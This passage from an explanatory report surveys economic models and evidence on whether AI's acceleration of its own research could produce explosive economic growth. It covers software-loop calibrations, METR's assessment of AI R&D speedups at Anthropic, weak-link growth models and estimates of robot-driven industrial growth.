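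The data cannot show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero, which Whitfill and Wu calculated while holding training compute constant. Because they had defined research compute as a third of training compute, that held research compute constant too, and only headcount could vary.

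Forethought argues that an elasticity estimated from factories is a poor guide to AI research. Factory studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Over long periods the elasticity tends to be closer to 1, possibly because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. That takes people years, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

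Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the largest models are growing too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which hiring more researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because labs were hiring very quickly.

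Forethought also thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which would rule out elasticities below about 0.77. It bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, and sceptics could disagree. Its best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, where the limit matters little at first. With ten times as much labour, progress would be 2.8 times faster at 0.83 and 3.2 times faster at 1. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without more hardware.

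### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition so they can put numbers into it. The loop sustains itself if three figures multiply to more than 1: the efficiency gained from extra research effort, the capability gained from extra efficiency, and the research effort gained from extra capability.

They set the return on research effort at 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume research effort has too. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across past models, 1% more effective compute was associated with about 0.065 more points. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research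 about 15% more productive for the improvement to sustain itself.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which matches 9% growth compounded over 16 points. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, adding up to about 2.4% before the effect dies out.

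Two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. Each input is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, though these cover different parts of training and different sizes of model. The table shows how the threshold changes if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research productivity needed per capability point |
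|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, 9% is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, and no lab publishes how it divides its research budget between staff, experiments and agents.

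The 0.065 is the best measured of the three figures, but it comes from the effect of extra compute. It applies to better algorithms only if doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. Some research finds that algorithms have improved more for large models than for small ones, so gains on a fixed stock of chips could be smaller.

The productivity figure is the weakest because it relies on what employees of an AI company say about their own work. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold rise is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its engineers now merge about eight times as much code as in 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, that makes them 2.8 times as productive, or 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code. The figure would then be 5–7% per point, or lower if AI writes longer code for the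 same job.

Controlled experiments have found much smaller gains, though with older models. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers finished 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both margins of error included zero. The true gain could be larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may have been missing from the experiment.

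Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, since research also needs chips. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has that weight and the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1, making researchers four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6. The 9% then falls to about 3%, a fifth of what the loop needs.

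The figure could also be higher now than its average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at an AI company's research so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

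The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure was 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

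METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was cautious because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures by April and attributed it to these models.

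Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including some that had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes would help others go faster.

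A doubling of the pace of progress does not show that the loop is self-sustaining, which would require progress to keep accelerating even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and compute. In the calibration, a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself turns each 1% gain into a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Such a loop would eventually double the pace of progress and hold it there, as long as outside inputs kept growing at their old rate. Further measurements could distinguish the two, because a weak loop would settle at a new pace while a self-sustaining one would go on to three and then five times the old pace.

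Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If research effort doubled in that time, the increase would meet the 15% threshold as long as the models gained no more than about 4.5 capability points. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

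Anthropic earlier estimated that AI would have to make its employees about 40 times more productive to double its overall progress, ten times the gain it observed then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that making researchers 40 times faster would do much more than double progress. METR's findings support Redwood's view. AI seems to have brought most of a doubling when employees claimed at most a 12-fold gain, so compute may limit research less than Anthropic had thought.

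Forecasters had expected a smaller speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

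Most of the acceleration so far comes from people working with AI rather than AI working alone. OpenAI's agents still finish no more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September that full automation would require AI to complete long chains of tasks reliably. At the time, OpenAI's models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a working day consisted of 32 such tasks and AI had to complete each on the first try, it would finish the day without help less than 1% of the time. This overstates the difficulty, because agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again.

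Naam also points out that models do much better on METR's benchmark than in OpenAI's laboratories. One leading model succeeded 80% of the time on benchmark tasks that take people three hours, but on OpenAI's research tasks, the models reached 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The correction above for the cost of chips put the loop at about a fifth of the required strength, which matches the low end of that range. But Naam wrote before METR's report, and the share of longer tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone had doubled between March and October.

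### Rising costs and easy checks

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt an explosion for a different reason. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of the self-improvement loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

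Rising costs alone do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. The condition can hold even if ideas become harder to find, as long as AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty does. Past costs per gain also reflect a period when human researchers did nearly all the work. If AI can do the same research for a small fraction of a researcher's salary, the cost per gain could start to fall. The finding is a bigger problem for the software-only case if the extra money went on chips, because companies could not keep up the pace with a fixed stock of chips.

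Patel expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow suddenly, as it did in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI overtakes people within a few years in any field where a computer can check its answers and it can practise thousands of times, and that AI research is such a field. Because AI works around the clock and about ten times as fast as a person, Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human one.

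Naam agrees that AI will become superhuman in fields where machines can generate unlimited practice and check every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. The disagreement is over how much of AI research meets those conditions. A computer can check a formal proof without running any experiments, and a company can test a faster way to run an existing model with almost as little computing. It is much harder to check whether a new architecture will still work at a hundred times the size, because small tests may be misleading and a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An automated researcher that does 50 times as much work a week would still have to wait for the result.

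## How much faster software would raise total output

Suppose the software loop sustains itself, and an AI company's algorithms become a thousand times more efficient within a few years on the chips it already owns. How much richer this makes everyone else depends on what the algorithms can do and how much of the economy is limited by things they can't speed up.

### Better algorithms without more output

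The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help researchers improve algorithms, while total output depends on broad ones, such as advising patients well or planning a building site. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic progress can accelerate without output accelerating.

The passthrough is the percentage rise in broad capabilities that comes from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. If it stays constant, broad capabilities accelerate whenever algorithms do. If it falls as efficiency rises, the percentage fall for each 1% gain in efficiency is subtracted from the strength of the loop. For example, if each 1% gain lowers the passthrough by 0.3%, the accelerating loop whose elasticities added up to 1.2 has a total of only 0.9 for broad capabilities, which is below the threshold of 1. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the rest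 of the economy grew at a declining rate.

The passthrough might fall because of a lack of data. A company can test code for speed thousands of times an hour, but it needs records of how patients fared to learn which advice helps them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration is more likely to come first in software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. They allow that an AI working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn a new job from very few examples, in which case narrow progress would quickly become broad.

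There is little evidence yet on how strongly output responds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Their answers mostly reflect experience with models much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to the effects of an AI as good as Fable 5.2 once companies have reorganised around it.

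### The limit set by everything else

Even an AI with broad capabilities can raise total output only so far if it speeds up one part of the economy and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the two parts are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Total output, as a multiple of today's, is then

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/*R* + *s*/*M*)

where *s* is the improving sector's share of spending today, *M* is that sector's output and *R* is the output of everything else, both also as multiples of today's. At present *M* and *R* are 1, so *Y* is 1. As *M* grows without limit, *s*/*M* shrinks to nothing, and with *R* unchanged *Y* rises towards 1/(1 − *s*) and stops there. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. A sector with half of all spending could at most double it.

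The limit arises because software's share of spending shrinks as software becomes abundant, so each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the economy. The result differs with other elasticities. The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes when one sector's output rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Sector with 2% of spending | Sector with 50% of spending |
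|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 32 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 1, software's share of spending never changes, so every tenfold improvement raises output by the same percentage, with no limit on the total gain. If the thousandfold gain in software took ten years, it would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. At an elasticity above 1, buyers replace other things with software as it improves. With an elasticity of 2, software's share of spending would climb from 2% to 39%, and each tenfold improvement would raise output by a larger percentage than the last.

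Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula for the ceiling as 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. They set σ at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because companies can also move tasks from people to machines. As further support, they cite the shrinking share of income that goes to computing, which Patel also mentioned. For American businesses, it has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com boom to 3.0%, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

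The evidence is good for computers as tools that people work with, but an AI that can do an accountant's job also competes with accountants. The relevant *s* is therefore the share of all work the AI can do, which may be far larger than the software industry's share. Jones and Tonetti consider an AI that does half of all paid work, worth about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At their elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only about 19%. At 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

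These figures are based on a formula that holds the rest of the economy's output fixed, so the accountants whom AI replaces add nothing to output elsewhere. If everyone AI replaced could move into the remaining work and be just as productive there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and the 19% gain would become 78%. For a sector with half of spending and an elasticity of 0.5, output would quadruple instead of doubling. Few accountants can do an electrician's work, so the true gain lies between these estimates and depends on how quickly people retrain.

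### Weak links over time

All these calculations assume that the set of tasks AI can do stays the same, but automation spreads. Jones and Tonetti model an economy that needs every task on a fixed list, such as tilling soil or attaching a tyre. A person or a machine can do each task, and companies switch to the machine once it is cheaper. The tasks that people still do are the "weak links" because output can't rise far above what the scarcest task allows.

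When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in each part of the American economy that Jones and Tonetti studied. They measured past automation by having ChatGPT list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

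To project the future, they add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed fraction of output pays for research that produces more ideas. They run this model once with machines improving at the rate seen across American business and once with every machine improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
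|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth per person in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the loop (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the slower case, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster one, incomes become infinite just before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. If 5% of tasks always did, unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. It would be hard to predict this slowdown from growth figures,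 because in the slower case an economy that automates everything and one that never can are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

Neither case fits the present well. The faster one has the American economy growing at about twice its actual rate in 2020, so it describes a break that had not happened by then. The slower one is close to the point where the outcome changes. By Jones and Tonetti's own approximation, the strength of the loop is

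(0.5% + 1.43 × *x*) / 3%

where *x* is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It passes 1 when *x* is 1.75%, and the measured rate is 1.7%. The measurement rests on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half as high, machines in the business sector would hardly have improved faster than people at all.

The stronger case for slow growth is historical. In an essay that Conversable Economist (2026) summarises, Jones notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed at about 2% a year, as it did after electricity, the combustion engine and antibiotics. Those inventions may have kept growth from falling below that rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over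 the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. When the post appeared in July, Jones's fastest scenario put growth in 2040 at 13%.

### What the weak-link model leaves out

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to an earlier draft, Coey (2026) finds the model a reasonable account of past growth but thinks it would persuade few people who expect AI to transform the economy. One reason is that, in the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a set pattern, whereas in practice companies would have strong incentives to aim research at whatever was holding up production.

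Suppose the economy has two equal halves with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and researchers can achieve ten doublings of productivity in total. If all ten go to one half, its output rises 1,024-fold but total output nearly doubles. If each half gets five, both rise 32-fold, and so does total output. The example assumes that a doubling is as easy to find in nursing as in software, which is disputed. Nursing and teaching have been expensive for decades, so anyone who found a safe way to double a nurse's output would have become rich. AI could make such doublings easier to find if it can be applied to any problem and can do the physical part of the work.

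Coey also objects that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas. In the model, research spending is a fixed fraction of output, so research can speed up only after the whole economy has grown. In the software loop, better AI speeds up AI research directly, before the wider economy grows. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such loop, so its forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is not evidence that the loop will fail.

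Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number, like that of machines, would grow with investment. They would relieve the main drag on growth, the slow increase in the supply of human labour. AI might also make people better at the tasks that remain theirs. In the model, a person or a machine does each task alone, so better AI doesn't help an electrician who still does the wiring. In practice, AI might find the fault before the electrician arrives. If this effect raised the growth of people's own productivity from 0.5% to 1% a year, with everything else as in the slower case, that would be enough to increase the strength of the loop from 0.95 to about 1.1, and growth would eventually explode. Coey builds none of these extensions and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

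### When higher output pays for more research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, and it gives the strongest result against the weak-link view. The model spreads research over several sectors and has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research plus just 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite.

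Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI and show how the economic loop can rescue a software loop that is too weak by itself. If the quantity of data doesn't matter, their condition is

*c* × *h* / (1 − *d*) + *y* × *c* + *e* × *y* × *c* / (1 − *d*) > 1

The letters *d*, *c* and *h* are the elasticities of the software loop. *y* is the percentage rise in output from 1% more AI capability, and *e* is the percentage rise in algorithmic improvements from 1% more research compute. The first term is the software loop alone. The second covers spending on chips to train larger models, and the third covers spending on chips for research. The formula assumes that chip purchases rise in line with output.

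Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration put the software loop at about 0.6 of the strength it needs. With *d* at 0.3, *c* at 2 and *e* at 0.6, the total is 0.79 if 1% more capability raises output by 0.05%, and progress still slows. If it raises output by 0.15%, the total is 1.16 and progress accelerates. Whether AI sets off rapid growth may therefore depend on how much capability raises output. Nobody has measured this effect well, and the executives' answers suggest that it has been small.

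Output here can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which pays for more chips whether or not GDP rises. Investors expecting later revenue have supplied most of the money so far. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and if output responds too little to AI, the economy will eventually be too small to keep paying for that growth. The economic loop is also slower than the software one because it requires building chips.

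The six-year result depends on where the simulation begins and on how easily machine work can replace other work, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. The simulation starts with AI doing all software research, but OpenAI's agents now finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. If AI also automates tasks worth 5% of spending in the other sectors, then at an elasticity of 1, a millionfold rise in the output of those tasks doubles total output, and the next millionfold rise doubles it again. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same tasks can never add more than about 5%.

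Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, growth of 20% a year requires machines to take over about an eighth of the remaining human tasks every year. The rate has been 1.7% in business generally and 4% in the computer industry. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is far higher, at about 60% of the remaining work every 131 days, but it comes from tasks that a person can do at a computer and an evaluator can score. Bottlenecks would hardly matter if AI took over care homes and building sites at anything like that pace, but at the computer industry's pace they would delay rapid growth by decades.

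### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti assume that every task on the list is essential. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work, which it can. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work permanently. After that, growth is limited by how fast the stock of compute expands.

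In Restrepo's model, the amount of any kind of work done is the human labour used plus the amount of labour that the compute used can match. If matching an hour of a lawyer's work takes two units of compute, and those two units could produce $50 of output elsewhere, the lawyer's wage settles at $50 an hour. Total output then becomes the sum of what compute produces and what people produce.

For example, suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of compute, and the economy starts with 100 units of compute, an amount that doubles every year. Labour's share of output starts at 50%. After ten years there are 102,400 units, output is about 500 times larger and labour's share is 0.1%, although workers earn the same as before. If they all stopped working then, output would barely change, which explains the paper's title.

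According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks machines may never take over much of what people do for a living now, because growth doesn't depend on that work and companies would have more valuable uses for compute. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, a night nurse's work eventually holds back the whole economy if no machine can do it, but in Restrepo's model growth doesn't need any work that compute can't do.

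The disagreement is partly over whether anything remains that compute can't do. Relational goods are an obvious candidate, since compute can't supply a human provider to a buyer who insists on one. They violate Restrepo's starting assumption, but they slow growth only if buyers won't accept more of other things in their place. Restrepo's result also describes the long run, once compute is abundant, and doesn't predict when that will happen.

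### Adoption in jumps

In all these models, smooth progress in AI produces a smooth path for output. Noahpinion's Noah Smith doubts that new technology works that way. He argues that companies adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that line of work then rises very quickly for a short time, until everyone has switched. He calls the result many "little local Singularities", and cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines.

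A small improvement in AI can be enough to make firms switch from human workers to AI. Suppose an insurer pays a person $10 to process a claim. An AI does it for $1, but each mistake costs $50 to fix. If the AI gets 20% of claims wrong, the average cost is $11 and the insurer keeps its staff. At 15%, the cost is $8.50 and every insurer has a reason to switch. After that, even an AI that made no mistakes would save only another $7.50 per claim.

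The effect on total growth depends on how many industries cross their thresholds at about the same time. If an economy consists of 50 equal industries and each becomes 50% more productive when it adopts AI, growth rises by about 1 percentage point if one industry adopts it each year, and by about 5 points if five do. Steady growth of 2% could be the sum of many such jumps, spread out by chance and by the slow arrival of new inventions. A software loop that improved AI very quickly could push many industries over their thresholds within a few years. That would cause a burst of growth even if no industry gained more than it did from electricity, but the burst would fade unless AI kept opening up new kinds of work.

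Some of the delay comes after the invention is ready. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that those ideas still help them grow. But the growth common to all firms, whatever their ideas, has fallen. This conflicts with the usual finding that ideas are getting harder to find. That finding is based on cases such as computer chips, where keeping up the old pace of progress now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971.

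If Fort and colleagues are right, millions of AI researchers might add less to output than growth models imply, because a shortage of ideas was not the main cause of slow growth. EIG suggests several other possible causes, including good methods spreading more slowly from leading firms to others, slower growth in the workforce, and rules that protect established companies. Digital workers could make up for a workforce that has stopped growing, and a cheap AI adviser might bring a small manufacturer the methods of the best one. But if AI invented a better way to build houses, it would add little to output where established builders could keep newcomers from using it.

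## How fast physical production could grow

Millions of AI researchers could design better factories and power stations, but somebody would still have to build them. Today the size of the workforce limits how much a country can build, however many machines it buys. If AI-controlled robots could do the physical work too, machines could build more machines, and growth would depend on how fast they could build them.

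### Growth from capital alone

When capital grows and the workforce doesn't, each new machine adds less than the last, so rich countries have relied on better technology to keep growing. But a new machine that comes with a robot to run it adds as much as the last one did. Output is then proportional to capital, and

*g* = *s* × *A* − *d*

where *g* is the growth rate, *s* is the fraction of output that people save and invest, *A* is yearly output per unit of capital, and *d* is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. The figures below are illustrative and set *d* at 5%.

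| Capital, in years of output | Share of output saved | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 35% |

In the first row, machines do all the work, yet growth is only a little above today's because people still consume three quarters of what the economy makes. The second row requires much more saving but no further inventions. In the third, each unit of capital also produces twice as much.

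*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* describes *A* as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If research keeps raising that number, growth speeds up every year. If a machine can do all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than human workers, even if the machine stays expensive.

### How fast returns diminish

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, objects that this reasoning works only if 1% more capital yields exactly 1% more output. If it yields even slightly less, growth eventually fades, and if it yields slightly more, output becomes infinite. The table applies this objection to the 60% savers above, assuming no new technology.

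| Extra output from 1% more capital | Growth at the start | Growth once capital is 10 times larger | Output when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 15% | It never stops |
| 0.9% | 13.5% | 9.8% | 260,000 times today's |
| 0.7% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 25 times today's |

If the figure is 0.9%, the knife edge hardly matters to anyone alive today, but at 0.7% it matters a great deal, so it is useful to know how far below 1% the figure is.

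Erdil and Besiroglu, whose paper the Foundation for American Innovation was answering, argue that new ideas can accelerate growth even if 1% more capital yields only about 0.7% more output, because in their model 1% more research effort raises productivity by 0.32%. The think tank expects that 0.32% to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. But the 0.32% estimate already reflects ideas getting harder to find, so it would fall only if the difficulty rose faster than it has so far. The think tank expects AI to cause a temporary and possibly dramatic acceleration, but not sustained growth of 30% a year.

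A figure near 1% also makes sense because a second copy of a factory, with the same machines, robots and supplies, should produce as much as the first. Returns diminish when some input can't be copied, such as land, ore or a task that only people can do. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, according to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*. If that share stayed at 5% after full automation, a 1% yearly improvement in technology would support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is a third. If other inputs can't easily replace the scarce resource, however, its share will rise and growth will eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek, who wrote the review, think this unlikely in the foreseeable future.

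### The reproduction rate of today's machines

Economists can also estimate how fast a machine economy could grow from records of what factories use. The US government's input-output tables list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other official data cover the buildings and machinery each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

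Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, combined these data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work using 2017 production methods, and that all output goes into making more machines, mines and factories. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest growth rate for such an economy, which is the highest rate at which every industry can grow at once using only what the others supply. To reach that rate, the mix of industries has to change, with construction rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

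The table shows how many months the economy would take to double. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment only | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and compute | 15 | 11 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 18 | 14 |
| Consumption by people | 36 | 26 |

The growth is faster than in the earlier examples partly because a machine economy doesn't need to build houses, shops or restaurants. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does the work of about four people, and a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, that can do the mental work of 130 people. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 15 months to 25. Binder later wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026)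 that a tenfold rise in these costs would not significantly affect growth, but this understates the effect in the original table.

These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of the series estimates how long the United States would take to reach that mix if consumption never fell below today's level. Machine and metal production could double within months, but electricity and other utilities are already large and need a lot of equipment, so they grow slowest. If people saved half of output and new capital took six months on average to come into use, energy output would first double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. In the model, a single planner directs all investment and the robots work perfectly from the first day, so the real transition would probably take longer.

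Other assumptions make the growth estimate too low. Robots don't need offices, payroll departments or cabs in their trucks. When capital doubles every year, it also makes sense to build cheap machines that wear out quickly. Older production methods may be better because they used more workers and less equipment, and robots would make labour cheap. Binder calculates that the maximum rate at which the American economy could grow with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as companies bought more machinery to save on staff. Correcting these assumptions cuts the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months.

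Binder argues that if some tasks still need people, workers replaced by robots elsewhere can do them. With one task in 20 left to people, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model gives only a 3.6-fold increase, mainly because it doesn't move displaced workers into the remaining tasks.

One reader who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder thought the series showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. That criticism is fair, because the result is a reply to economists who think physical production could not grow this fast even with robots, and it gives no reason to expect the robots soon.

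### Chips and lead times

Input-output tables lump many products together, which can hide a shortage of one of them. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on extremely complex factories and lithography machines, and may be unable to double production every year, however much buyers pay. The reply is that data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it could spend far more on chips without slowing much. Robots might also work with chips from older production lines, which are easier to expand.

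As with transformers, though, a small share of output does little to prevent a shortage. More money can add factories, but it may not shorten the sequence of steps needed to build the first one. Binder accepts that chips, robots and vehicles could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

Binder also counts only the time it takes to build something, not the time a customer waits for delivery. Makers of turbines and transformers have backlogs of several years, which Binder assumes would clear once production expanded. That assumption is sensible for an economy that has been growing fast for a decade, but too optimistic for the first few years, when every investor would be ordering the same equipment.

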